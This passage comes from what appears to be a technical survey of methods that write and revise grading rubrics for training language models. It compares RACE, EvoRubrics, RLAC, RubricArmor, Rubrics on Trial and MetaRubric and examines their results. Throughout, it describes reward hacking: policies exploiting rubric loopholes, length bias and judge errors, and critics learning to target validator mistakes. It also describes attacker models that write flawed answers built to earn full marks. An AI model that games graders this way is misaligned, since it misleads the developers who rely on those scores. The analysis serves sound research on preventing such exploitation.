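| RACE, aims to exclude 10% of groups | 71.4 |

RACE scored higher than EvoLM on all eight benchmarks. It used 200 rubric updates, compared with 500 for EvoLM, although each rubric update takes twice as many judge calls as a policy update.

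The ablations support one part of the design, the combination of sorting with flexible phases, because sorting the groups but keeping 50-step phases gave the same average as EvoLM. But almost any change to RACE removed most of its lead, including changes to settings that have little to do with the main idea. If the adjustment tightens the first check as described above, aiming to exclude 10 percent of groups instead of 20 should mainly make this happen sooner, so the resulting 1.6-point drop is surprising.

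Some of these differences may be chance. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, RACE scored 72.3 with its normal settings, 66.4 with shorter target phases and 63.8 with the lower exclusion target. BBH alone accounts for about a third of RACE's lead over EvoLM, and in one set of ablations, different versions of EvoLM scored from 61.5 to 71.0 on it. Chen and colleagues ran RACE three times but do not report how much the results varied.

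The RACE comparison takes its baseline scores from earlier reports. All of them match the results that Li and colleagues published for twelve benchmarks, but RACE leaves out four of these and explains the omission only for IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Leaving out the four reduces EvoLM's lead over GPT-4.1's static rubrics from 2.6 points to 0.3. Most of that drop comes from omitting HumanEval+, a programming test on which EvoLM scored 86.2 and the policy trained with GPT-4.1's rubrics scored 58.7.

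Using the published scores probably did not favor RACE by much. On the four remaining benchmarks for which Chen and colleagues also give their own rerun results, EvoLM averaged 66.6 in the rerun and 66.5 in the published results, while RACE averaged 68.0.

The benchmark results are harder to interpret as evidence about rubrics, because all eight benchmarks have correct answers and the case for rubrics rests on tasks that don't. The comparison omits AlpacaEval, the one open-ended test among the original twelve, where static rubrics from GPT-4.1 beat EvoLM 45.5 to 42.2. The average score also seems insensitive to rubric quality. In one version of EvoLM, only 23 percent of rubrics had a valid format by the end of training, yet its policy averaged 69.5 on the twelve benchmarks, slightly above the full method.

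### Who decides which answer is better

A more basic problem is that the rubric writer's reward depends on the old rubric's scores. RACE treats the stored answer that scored higher as the better one, even though it stored the pair because that rubric could not separate the answers properly. Nothing outside the failed rubric and its judge confirms the order.

Suppose the rubric for chest pain has no criterion for false drug warnings. One reply contains a false warning but scores 0.92 because it is more detailed, while a sound reply scores 0.90. RACE stores the reply with the false warning as the better one. If a candidate rubric adds a criterion against false statements and the judge then scores the sound reply 0.05 higher, the candidate gets the lowest possible reward. A candidate that gives more weight to detail gets a positive reward. Training then moves the rubric writer away from the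 correction the rubric needed.

When the two answers have exactly the same score, RACE orders them by a fixed rule. The writer doesn't see the answers, so it cannot learn which one the rule will favor, and over many pairs the arbitrary orders cancel out and leave only noise. A consistent bias in the judge does more harm. If the judge slightly prefers longer answers on most prompts, the writer can learn to produce rubrics that strengthen this preference.

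Chen and colleagues report that only 5.2 percent of old differences were smaller than 0.025, which would make nearly arbitrary orders rare. This is hard to reconcile with the collapse rate, because a quarter of all groups had exactly equal scores, and each of these enters the pool with a difference of zero unless its answers are too similar.

The old order can't be wrong most of the time, or training on it would have made the rubrics worse. On RewardBench 2, where the better answer is known, RACE's rubrics scored 49.2 percent, compared with 46.0 percent for EvoLM's. But the order may still be wrong for answers with faults that a rubric consistently misses.

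EvoLM avoids relying on the old rubric by treating later answers as better, but this assumes that training improves the policy. In a run like the medical one by Mahmoud and colleagues, where judges who saw no rubric mostly preferred the untrained model, EvoLM would label most pairs backwards and train its rubric writer to reward the deterioration. Li and colleagues also tried two other ways of making pairs. In one, the worse answer responds to a question that the model guessed from the better answer. In the other, the model sees a rubric while writing the better answer but not the worse one. Each averaged 68.6 percent, close to the 69.3 percent from comparing later and earlier answers, so a developer could use either one without assuming that training improves the policy.

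Other systems use evidence from outside the rubric. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RLCER, which applies rubrics to the reasoning that precedes an answer in mathematics. A criterion counts only if some sampled solutions meet it and others don't, and if meeting it correlates with a correct final answer (above 0.2). The model is rewarded for the share of its criteria that qualify. With this reward, the criteria became harder to satisfy during training, whereas without it the policy gradually learned to satisfy them. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter policy solved 37.5 percent of problems, compared with 34.8 percent when only the final answer counted. Testing criteria this way requires tasks with known answers.

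*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, which uses pairs of answers labeled to show which is better. It trains the rubric writer and the judge in turn to reproduce these labels, then uses both to train a policy. Because the answers are collected beforehand, the labels may not cover faults that the policy develops later.

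In *EvoRubric*, one model writes both the answers and the criteria, and a frozen copy of the initial model rejects criteria that are false, unsupported or redundant. For each prompt, the model proposes four sets of criteria. Only the set whose scores agree best with the other sets' scores can add to the pool, which holds at most ten criteria. The system also removes saturated criteria. Agreement doesn't prove the sets are right, since one model wrote them all and they may share its errors.

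The frozen copy's check made a large difference, even though the copy is no more capable than the policy was at the start. Three annotators examined the final criteria for 20 medical prompts and found 5.1 percent of the criteria invalid with the check and 39.1 percent without it. On LLMEval-Med, a Chinese medical benchmark, the policy trained without the check scored 47.8, below the untrained model's 49.3, while the full system scored 53.8. Averaged over five benchmarks and three training runs, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 56.3, compared with 53.2 when a separate, untrained model of the same size wrote the criteria. People who compared the two policies' answers to 50 medical prompts preferred *EvoRubric*'s on 21 and the other policy's on 14, a difference that could be due to chance. They favored *EvoRubric*'s answers most clearly for conciseness and relevance, two qualities that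 had declined when Mahmoud and colleagues trained on static rubrics.

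## Adversarial refinement: EvoRubrics, RLAC and RubricArmor

In adversarial refinement, one model is rewarded for finding where another fails. RACE, the alternating scheme of Chen and colleagues, instead rewards its rubric writer for separating two stored answers, so the writer has no opponent. RLAC trains a critic to find mistakes in the policy's answers. RubricArmor has an attacker write bad answers that still get full marks, which exposes gaps in the rubric. EvoRubrics sets a rubric writer only loosely against the policy, because the writer is rewarded when the answers get unequal scores, not when they all fail.

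A model rewarded for finding failures can exploit that reward by setting impossible requirements or flagging trivial flaws. Each design therefore needs an outside check on whether a failure is real. EvoRubrics uses physicians' rubrics, RLAC uses an external validator, and RubricArmor uses additional language models to check each attack and repair.

### EvoRubrics: a writer and a policy that learn at every step

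EvoRubrics is the method for which Ding and colleagues used OnlineRubrics as a baseline. (Despite the name, it is unrelated to *EvoRubric*.) The policy and the rubric writer share one Qwen3 model, each with its own small set of trainable weights. At every step, the policy writes four answers to a medical question, and the writer produces four rubrics of 9 to 11 criteria without seeing the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2, the judge, grades each answer under each rubric. An answer's reward is its average score over the four rubrics, and rubric *j* earns

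$$R_j = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\text{spread}_j + \text{diversity}_j + \text{alignment}_j + \text{improvement}_j\right)$$

Spread is the standard deviation of the four answers' scores. Diversity measures how far apart the criteria are in meaning. Alignment is the judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how closely the rubric resembles the physicians' rubric for the same question. For improvement, the policy revises its answers using the new rubric, and the judge measures how much their scores on the physicians' rubric increase. GRPO then updates both the policy and the writer.

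Suppose the writer produces these four rubrics for the chest-pain question, each with a diversity of 0.3:

| What the rubric asks for | Scores of the four answers | Spread | Alignment | Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basics that every answer covers | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.275 |
| Basics, plus something no answer has | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Basics, without false drug warnings | 1, 1, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.350 |
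| Basics, with an opening summary | 0.8, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 |

The average reward is 0.275, so training reinforces the rubric against false drug warnings and discourages the rubrics that make the impossible demand and ask for an opening summary. But the policy update weights all four rubrics equally, so the second answer, which is sound but has no summary, ties at 0.75 with the third, which has a summary and a false warning. A bad rubric therefore still affects one policy update before training makes such rubrics rarer.

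The spread term discourages impossible criteria, because a criterion that no answer meets adds nothing to the spread. If the criterion carries positive points, it also raises the maximum that EvoRubrics divides scores by, which shrinks the differences on the other criteria. For example, adding an unreachable 5-point criterion to a rubric worth 20 points cuts the spread by a fifth. However, the spread term also discourages criteria that the policy could learn to meet later, the kind that RARE deliberately keeps.

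Alignment and improvement are the safeguards against irrelevant criteria, but one rubric that Ding and colleagues print suggests they can fail. The question asks for urgent warning signs in severe throat swelling. The rubric deducts 7 points for listing specific signs such as stridor (noisy breathing caused by a narrowed airway) and 6 points for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. A good answer should include both, but it would then lose 13 points on a rubric whose positive criteria total 32. Like RLER's ranking by standard deviation, the spread term cannot detect that a criterion subtracts points when it should add them. A similarity rating can also miss this error because the rubric covers the right topics.

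### What EvoRubrics gained, and what the physicians' rubrics contributed

Ding and colleagues also trained a version without physicians' rubrics. It has no alignment term and measures improvement with the writer's own rubric, so the writer can be rewarded for requesting anything that is easy to add, such as a cheerful closing line. The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter policy. The two medical columns give average points per answer, FollowBench gives the percentage of instructions followed in full, and MT-Bench gives a 1-to-10 rating of the second reply in a conversation.

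| Training | HealthBench-Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.62 | 15.14 | 47.76 | 6.82 |
| Supervised only | 13.04 | 12.35 | 38.76 | 6.44 |
| Physicians' static rubrics | 15.82 | 11.41 | 32.50 | 4.01 |
| EvoRubrics, no physicians' rubrics | 18.85 | 11.32 | 34.47 | 4.84 |
| EvoRubrics | 20.80 | 16.36 | 53.92 | 7.11 |

Without the physicians' rubrics, EvoRubrics kept most of its gain on HealthBench-Hard, which resembles the training data, but fell below its supervised starting point on the other three tests. Training directly on the physicians' rubrics caused similar losses, so those rubrics alone do not prevent the problem. With the 8-billion-parameter policy, EvoRubrics beat static rubrics on HealthBench-Hard by a smaller margin, 22.97 to 20.47.

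Only part of the gain comes from training the writer. A version with a frozen writer also beat the physicians' static rubrics, possibly because averaging over four rubrics makes the reward less noisy and ties less common. The 4-billion-parameter policy earned 36.6 percent of the available HealthBench points with the full writer reward and 27.8 percent with static rubrics. Versions that lacked one or more parts of the writer's reward earned between 29.1 and 34.5 percent.

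The writer's rubrics became only slightly better at matching human preferences. On RubricBench, grading with the smaller writer's rubrics picked the answer people preferred 51.9 percent of the time, up from 48.9 percent before training. Guessing would score about 50 percent. These results again come from single runs, and the judge used in training also graded the HealthBench test. Ding and colleagues warn that two roles built on the same model may amplify shared biases, and that the criteria may become too narrow.

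### RLAC: checking the most likely flaw

Mian Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RLAC*, replace the list of criteria with a critic that picks one criterion for each answer. They begin with tasks in which an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion. If $R(a,c)$ is 1 when answer *a* meets criterion *c* and 0 otherwise, the reward for the whole answer is the lowest of these values. A critic $\kappa$ can search for that lowest value, which gives the objective

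$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\; c \sim \kappa(\cdot \mid a)}\left[R(a,c)\right]$$

The policy $\pi$ is trained to write answers that pass, and the critic is trained to name a criterion they fail. If the critic names a failed criterion whenever one exists, checking only the criterion it names gives the same reward as checking every criterion.

In the main experiment, the policy writes short biographies, and a round works as follows:

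1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each one and names a claim that is probably false, along with the sentence that contains it. The example in its instructions is a biography that has Albert Einstein born in New York City.
3. The validator checks that the sentence really makes this claim, so the critic cannot win by inventing a mistake. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia.
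4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. If the claim is true, the policy earns 1 and the critic 0.
5. Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse texts, updates the policy with passing and failing biographies. It updates the critic with real flaws and false alarms.

Before training, Qwen3-8B puts about 34 claims into an eight-sentence biography. The baseline, FactTune-FS, checks every claim, which took 438,949 validator calls over training. RLAC used 76,800, which is 5.7 times fewer. It raised the share of claims that Wikipedia supports from 0.653 to 0.889, compared with 0.867 for FactTune-FS. For four-sentence biographies, RLAC used 4.4 times fewer calls. The reduction is larger for longer biographies because they contain more claims, but the critic still names only one at a time. These counts exclude the compute used to run and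 train the critic.

The saving depends on the critic's skill. About 11 percent of the claims in the final biographies were still false, so checking one at random would rarely find a mistake. By round 16, roughly 40 percent of the claims the trained critic flagged were false, compared with 19 percent for a frozen critic. A more accurate critic also makes it less likely that every biography passes, which would leave no advantages or preference pairs to train on. If outcomes were independent, all ten biographies would pass 12 percent of the time with the frozen critic but less than 1 percent of the time with the trained one.

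A policy can also satisfy a critic by stating fewer facts. With a frozen critic, the 4-billion-parameter policy had a slightly higher share of supported claims than with a trained one (0.825 against 0.817), but it stated fewer correct facts per biography (17.8 against 21.6). Even the 8-billion-parameter RLAC policy stated slightly fewer correct facts than the FactTune-FS policy (24.3 against 25.1). The same fact-checking tool served as both validator and test, so the test would not reveal whether the policy had learned to exploit the tool's errors.

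### Where a validator is available

For programming, the critic writes an input intended to make the policy's program fail. The validator runs the input through both this program and a reference program and compares the outputs. Starting from two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, RLAC averaged 53.2 and 56.6 percent on the programming benchmarks, compared with 52.3 and 55.9 percent for training on a fixed set of tests. RLAC ran 192,000 tests in training, 97.5 percent fewer than the fixed-test baseline's 7.86 million, but it also used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. It ran about 96 tests per problem, compared with 357 for the baseline, so the critic accounts for a nearly fourfold reduction and the smaller dataset for the rest.

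The reference programs came from another language model, and Mian Wu and colleagues kept only those that passed nearly all the original tests. These programs may still be wrong on the unusual inputs that the critic looks for. The critic gets the same reward for a validator's mistake as for a real flaw, so training can teach it to seek out such mistakes. In an extreme test with random verdicts, the 4-billion-parameter policy's share of supported claims ended at 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619.

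This restricts RLAC to tasks with a dependable way of checking individual claims. Wikipedia can confirm a date of birth, and running a program can confirm its output, but neither can determine whether a reply about chest pain has the right tone or a ghost story has a satisfying ending. A language model could be the validator, but a critic that searches for failures would encounter the validator's errors more often than a fixed rubric does. Mian Wu and colleagues expect RLAC to work for stories and scientific texts but did not test it on either.

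### RubricArmor: attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for a rubric's weaknesses before any policy trains on it. A model first writes a rubric from the question alone. RubricArmor then repeats these steps:

1. An attacker sees the question, the rubric and the record of earlier attempts. It writes a complete answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the flaw.
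2. The verifier, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the answer on each criterion. The attack can succeed only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which does not see the rubric, decides whether the flaw is present and does substantial harm.
4. If it confirms the flaw, a repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch this flaw and similar ones.
5. The verifier grades the same answer again. RubricArmor accepts the repair only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change.

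The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted repair. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite plays every role except the verifier.

In one example, a rubric checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. The attacking answer names Paris but places it in Asia, and the repair adds a criterion about location. In another, a rubric asks for a definition of convergence but doesn't say what the definition must contain, so a wrong definition passes. The repair adds the correct meaning to the criterion. *CARE* (2026) makes the same distinction for exploits that appear during training. It adds a criterion where one is missing and rewrites a criterion that has a loophole.

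On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1 percent of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 70.1 percent for the original rubrics and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7 percent when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out flawed answers, and to 72.8 percent when it wrote answers that met the rubric but had no deliberate flaw. On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them.

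Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 questions from real users. The next table compares the original rubrics with their repaired versions. The AlpacaEval win rates are adjusted for length, and the Arena-Hard win rates for style.

| Test | Policy | No training | Original rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-3B | 15.62 | 18.18 | 24.34 |
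| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.93 | 30.24 | 33.64 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen3-4B | 39.95 | 41.73 | 42.43 |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.55 | 28.10 | 29.23 |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.52 | 54.11 | 56.60 |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen3-4B | 72.01 | 72.45 | 75.62 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 25.19 | 25.41 | 27.19 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 28.91 | 29.60 | 32.20 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen3-4B | 35.28 | 36.02 | 37.94 |

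(The HealthBench-Hard scores use a different way of averaging from those for EvoRubrics, so the two sets are not comparable.)

Repair helped in every row. The HealthBench-Hard gains of 1.8 to 2.6 points are the most convincing, because neither the repair nor the training used the physicians' criteria. But the results are single figures without margins of error. Yang, Zhang and colleagues also did not measure exploitation during training, for instance by having a stronger judge regrade the answers, and they call their evidence against reward hacking indirect.

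The repaired rubrics stay fixed during training, so they can still saturate.

### When the check on an attack is wrong

RubricArmor repairs only the flaws that its quality judge detects. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a judgment can vary. Its questions press for a firm conclusion that the supplied evidence cannot support. Claude Opus 5 attacked rubrics written by eleven models. An attack succeeded if its answer made an unsupported claim and scored at least as high as an honest answer. On 150 questions, attacks succeeded 8 to 26 percent of the time, depending on which model wrote the rubrics.

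Qin and colleagues tested one model's rubrics on 45 harder questions using three different systems to check for unsupported claims, while keeping the rubrics, answers and scores the same. The number of successful attacks was 15, 34 or 30, depending on the checker. If the two stricter checkers were right, a repair process using the most lenient one would have left at least half of the weaknesses in place, but if they were wrong, using them would have led to repairs for flaws that did not exist.

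Their definition of a successful attack also covers cases that RubricArmor ignores. If a flawed reply about chest pain scores 0.8 and a sound one scores 0.6, RubricArmor does not repair the rubric because the flawed reply did not get full marks, but GRPO would still reinforce it over the sound one.

One of RubricArmor's examples contains a criterion that no honest answer can meet. The question asks for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes, but the evidence includes no prevention trials. The criterion gives full credit for "0.0%", although a lack of trials doesn't show that the drug never works. The attacking answer scored 100 and the honest one 36. A repair could introduce a criterion like this, because RubricArmor requires the bad answer to lose credit but never checks that a good answer keeps it. The reviewing model has to notice the problem from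 the criterion's wording.

Xu, Potje and colleagues (2026), in *SibylSense*, guard against this with expert answers. They warn that criteria chosen for separating answers may be ones that even a reference answer fails. They therefore value criterion *c* by

$$\Delta(c) = v(o^*, c) - \text{mean}_o\, v(o, c)$$

where $v$ is the verifier's score, $o^*$ is the expert answer and the mean runs over the policy's answers. If the expert answer gets no credit on a criterion, its value cannot rise above zero. SibylSense stores valuable criteria as examples for a frozen rubric writer, trains a policy to satisfy the resulting rubrics, and then looks for new criteria that separate the expert answers from the policy's improved ones. The experiments needed only eight expert answers, but the method also undervalues good requirements that the expert happened to miss.

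### Attacking before or during training

A rubric repaired in advance keeps the advantages of any fixed rubric, most importantly that an expert can review it before it influences a policy. Its weakness is that the attacker may miss exploits that the policy later finds. RubricArmor's attacker makes a few attempts per question, whereas a policy writes many answers over hundreds of steps and repeats whatever earns credit. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, the policy put Python code into a literature survey, which few attackers would have tried.

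An opponent that trains alongside the policy receives outputs with such habits as they appear, or is at least trained on the scores of those outputs. When Mian Wu and colleagues froze their programming critic, the share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent in three rounds, but it stayed above 39 percent when the critic kept training. However, nobody can review the critic's choices in advance, and the reward may rise because the policy has improved or because the critic has become weaker.

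The changing target can also mislead the policy. In RLAC's early rounds, the critic often named trivial or nonexistent errors, and the share of supported claims fell slightly, from 0.653 to 0.641 on a test of 50 people, before recovering. EvoRubrics writes new rubrics at every visit to a question, so the same answer can earn a different reward each time. The paper does not report how much the rewards fluctuated or how many criteria no answer could meet. Counting such criteria throughout training, as RuACT did for its rubrics, would show whether the rubric writer was setting criteria that the policy could not yet meet.

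None of these experiments compares repair before training with repair during it on the same policy and questions. Yang, Zhang and colleagues consider the approaches complementary. A developer could start with repaired rubrics, pause training at intervals, and run the quality judge on full-scoring answers from the policy instead of from an attacker. Experts would then need to review only the new repairs, and the rubric would stay fixed between pauses.

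## Testing whether a revised rubric is better than the old one

Most of the systems described so far accept a new criterion if it separates the current answers or if a model approves its wording. Neither test shows that training on the criterion will improve the policy. For example, a criterion that asks for an opening summary may split a group of replies about chest pain in half without favoring the better ones.

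The scores recorded during training don't settle the question either, because each revision changes the scale. Suppose a developer revises the chest-pain rubric at step 200 and stores some answers from that step. At step 400, the same judge scores the stored answers and new ones on both rubrics:

| Answers from | Old rubric | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Step 200 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Step 400 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

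The policy gained 0.20 on the revised rubric and lost only 0.03 on the old one. The training log appears to show a decline, from 0.95 before the revision to 0.80 at step 400, because it switches from the old rubric to the revised one. Whether the policy improved depends on whether the new criteria describe better answers.

The most direct test is to train one policy on each rubric and compare the policies on a fixed evaluation. Tian and colleagues did this for three revisions of their shared rubrics, but repeating it for every proposed criterion would cost far too much.

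### Trying out a criterion on pairs of answers

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics on Trial*, replace the trained policies with pairs of written answers. Their system builds a rubric for each prompt from nothing, usually by proposing one criterion at a time. Each proposed criterion *c* goes through a trial:

1. A model writes an answer, $a^+$, that meets *c* and the current rubric.
2. The model edits $a^+$ as little as possible, so that the result, $a^-$, violates *c* but still meets the current rubric.
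3. Separately, the model writes the best answer it can that violates *c* but meets the current rubric. This is $b^-$.
4. It edits $b^-$ as little as possible to meet *c*, which gives $b^+$.
5. A comparator that sees only the task and the answers judges each pair. The criterion enters the rubric only if $a^+$ beats $a^-$ and $b^+$ beats $b^-$.

One example shows why the trial needs the second pair. The task is to pick the prime from several numbers, and the current rubric requires the answer 29. The proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. Removing those steps from $a^+$ leaves only "Answer: (C)", so $a^+$ wins the first pair because it includes an explanation. But $b^-$ already includes a one-step explanation, that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting this explanation in two doesn't improve it, so the second pair ties and the system rejects the criterion.

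Yang, Pan and colleagues also tested whether comparing answers works better than reading the rubrics. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro add one plausible but harmful criterion to each of 200 sound rubrics from each of three benchmarks. Two other models then tried to identify the better rubric. The table shows their success rates in percent, with a tie counting as half a success.

| Rubrics from | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reading rubrics | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, comparing answers | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reading rubrics | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, comparing answers |
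|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 72 | 84 | 36 | 77 |
| HealthBench | 40 | 91 | 15 | 76 |
| ResearchQA | 38 | 73 | 34 | 65 |

In five of six cases, the models that read the rubrics did worse than guessing. The harmful criteria were written to deceive, so the results may overstate the problem for ordinary revisions. The results are still a reason for caution about systems such as RubricArmor, in which a reviewing model approves a repair partly on its wording.

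### When the pairs predict the result of training

A theorem connects the trial to training. Let $g(y)$ be the quality of answer *y*, $\pi$ the untrained policy and $\pi_r$ the policy after training on rubric *r*. A developer wants to know the trained policy's average quality, $\mu(r)$, but can estimate only the average quality of the untrained policy's answers that meet every criterion in *r*:

$$\mu(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}[g(y)], \qquad \hat\mu(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[g(y) \mid y \text{ meets } r]$$

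Theorem 1 states that the estimate ranks two rubrics in the same order as training would:

$$\hat\mu(r_{\text{new}}) > \hat\mu(r_{\text{old}}) \iff \mu(r_{\text{new}}) > \mu(r_{\text{old}})$$

In other words, if answers that meet the new rubric are better on average than answers that meet the old one, training on the new rubric gives the better policy. This requires several assumptions:

- The untrained policy sometimes meets each rubric in full.
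- After training, the policy always does.
- Training changes the policy no more than this requires, as measured by KL divergence. The policy drops the answers that fail the rubric and keeps the others in their original proportions.
- The quality measure is independent of the rubric, and the verdicts on which answers meet the rubric are correct.

If these hold, the trained policy is simply the untrained one without its failing answers, so $\mu(r)$ equals $\hat\mu(r)$.

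Suppose the untrained policy writes these replies about chest pain:

| Replies | Share | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the old rubric and the new criterion | 20% | 0.9 |
| Meet only the old rubric | 30% | 0.5 |
| Fail the old rubric | 50% | 0.3 |

The estimate for the old rubric is (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.66. For the new rubric it is 0.9, so the new criterion should improve the trained policy by 0.24. The same figure follows from

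$$\hat\mu(r_{\text{new}}) - \hat\mu(r_{\text{old}}) = (1 - p_c)\,\Delta_c$$

Here $p_c = 0.4$ is the share of replies meeting the old rubric that also meet *c*, and $\Delta_c = 0.4$ is the difference in quality between those that meet *c* and those that don't. The two pairs in the trial are meant to test whether $\Delta_c$ is positive.

Theorem 2 relaxes the second assumption, so that training only has to raise the share of answers that meet the rubric to some level $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, average quality in the example is 0.795 for the new rubric and 0.588 for the old one. The theorem also requires that answers meeting the old rubric are at least as good as the untrained policy's average, which is 0.48 here. If the untrained policy already meets the new rubric at least 80 percent of the time, neither rubric changes it. A saturated criterion can therefore pass the trial and still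 leave the policy unchanged, so developers also need to check whether the current answers differ on it.

A strong policy is most likely to break the third assumption, because it can find unusual ways to meet the rubric and use them more often. Suppose one in twenty of the replies that meet the new rubric does so by listing every conceivable warning and has a quality of 0.14. The other nineteen average 0.94, so the overall average is still 0.9. If such lists are the surest way to get full marks, training will make them more common. Once they exceed 35 percent of replies, the average quality of the policy trained on the new rubric falls below 0.66, the result predicted for the old rubric.

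The medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests that this can happen. Under Theorem 2, training can make the policy worse only if the answers that met the rubric were below average to begin with. Yet judges who saw no rubric mostly preferred the untrained model. Either the rubric favored worse answers from the start or training changed more than the theorem allows.

The trial is also only an approximation, because the theorem concerns averages over the policy's own answers, while the trial uses two pairs written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A criterion that improves DeepSeek's best answer may be one that a 3-billion-parameter policy never meets, like the unreachable criteria in RuACT.

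### Better rubrics before training

Yang, Pan and colleagues used their rubrics to choose between answers in nine test sets. They chose the better answer 79.2 percent of the time, compared with 71.1 percent using rubrics written in one pass and 76.0 percent using ChaseTail, an earlier method that refines rubrics by comparing strong answers. Accuracy fell to 74.3 percent when the comparator read the rubrics instead of the answers. It was 76.1 percent with only the first pair and 77.3 percent with only the second, so the second is the better choice for a developer who can use only one pair.

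They also trained three policies with GRPO on about 2,000 questions from real users. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates in percent, and the HealthBench-Hard scores are averages over five aspects of quality.

| Test | Policy | No training | One-pass rubrics | ChaseTail | Rubrics on Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7 | 18.8 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1 | 31.9 | 35.7 | 38.5 |
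| AlpacaEval | Qwen3-4B | 40.2 | 42.2 | 43.7 | 44.0 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen2.5-3B | 25.1 | 25.9 | 26.9 | 27.5 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 29.0 | 29.8 | 31.7 | 31.8 |
| HealthBench-Hard | Qwen3-4B | 35.7 | 36.6 | 37.1 | 37.7 |

The results point in a consistent direction, but several leads over ChaseTail are small and no margins of error are given. The policies also improved more in completeness than in accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, completeness on HealthBench-Hard rose by 5.4 points and accuracy by 0.5. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 19.3 points without the length correction and by 9.5 with it. The trial therefore did not remove the rubrics' tendency to reward longer, fuller answers, although the comparator's instructions say that length is no advantage in itself.

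Yang, Pan and colleagues kept each rubric fixed during training, so these results support using the trial to choose a starting rubric. To test a revision mid-run, a developer should draw the answers from the current policy, because the revision will change that policy.

### Clarifying criteria without changing what they require

*MetaRubric* revises criteria during training but keeps the original requirement fixed. It mainly targets what the paper calls vacuous credit, where the judge marks a criterion as met even though the answer omits what the criterion requires. For example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure, and the rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. An answer that only says guidelines vary by region still gets credit.

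In one test, GPT-5.5 removed the required content from 1,000 answers that had earned credit. GPT-4o-mini still gave the edited answers credit 82.0 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini did so 69.8 percent of the time.

During training, *MetaRubric* pairs each prompt with a counterfactual version that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age from 40 to 60. Each version has its own rubric, so a stock answer that ignores the patient's age should lose points on at least one of them. For each criterion, the judge scores whether the answer fulfills it, contains the required content and has support for what it says, and only the lowest of the three scores counts.

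The system then compares all 16 answers, eight for each version of the prompt, in one GRPO group. This is a problem because a single update then compares scores from different rubrics. If all eight answers to the original prompt score 0.8 and all eight answers to the counterfactual prompt score 0.6, GRPO reinforces every answer to the original prompt, even though none is better than the others for that prompt.

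After each stage of policy training, the system adjusts the weights. It groups criteria by importance and by how they change between the two versions of the prompt. Groups that the policy fails more often than average gain weight:

$$\tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + 0.1\,(L_g - \bar L), \qquad w_k = \omega_h\, e^{\tau_g}$$

Here $L_g$ is the failure rate of group *g*, $\bar L$ is the average over the groups, and $\omega_h$ is the base weight for the criterion's importance. If the policy fails a group 70 percent of the time and the average is 40 percent, a weight of 6 grows to 6.18. Limits on $\tau_g$ keep every weight within about 20 percent of its base value, so an optional criterion cannot outweigh an essential one.

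A model may also propose new wording for one criterion, based on a recent answer from the policy. For example, "considers the patient's location" can become "asks for the patient's location". The system accepts the change only if the new wording raises agreement with reference verdicts by more than 0.02 on 20 held-out cases and a separate review finds that the requirement is still the same.

The reference verdicts use the original criteria, so this test checks whether the judge applies an old requirement more accurately. It cannot show that the requirement matters or add a missing requirement against false drug warnings. The threshold is also low. If each case contributes one verdict, agreement moves in steps of 0.05, and one additional match is enough to meet it. GPT-5.4-mini is the judge, proposer, reviewer and source of the reference verdicts, so the test would miss any misreading it makes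 in every role.

The researchers report 4,727 revised criteria for HealthBench, which is hard to reconcile with their published settings of at most one proposal per stage. Even with 4,000 training conversations and a new stage after every update, three passes at nine prompt pairs per update would allow only about 1,300 revisions.

### Whether MetaRubric's final rubric was better

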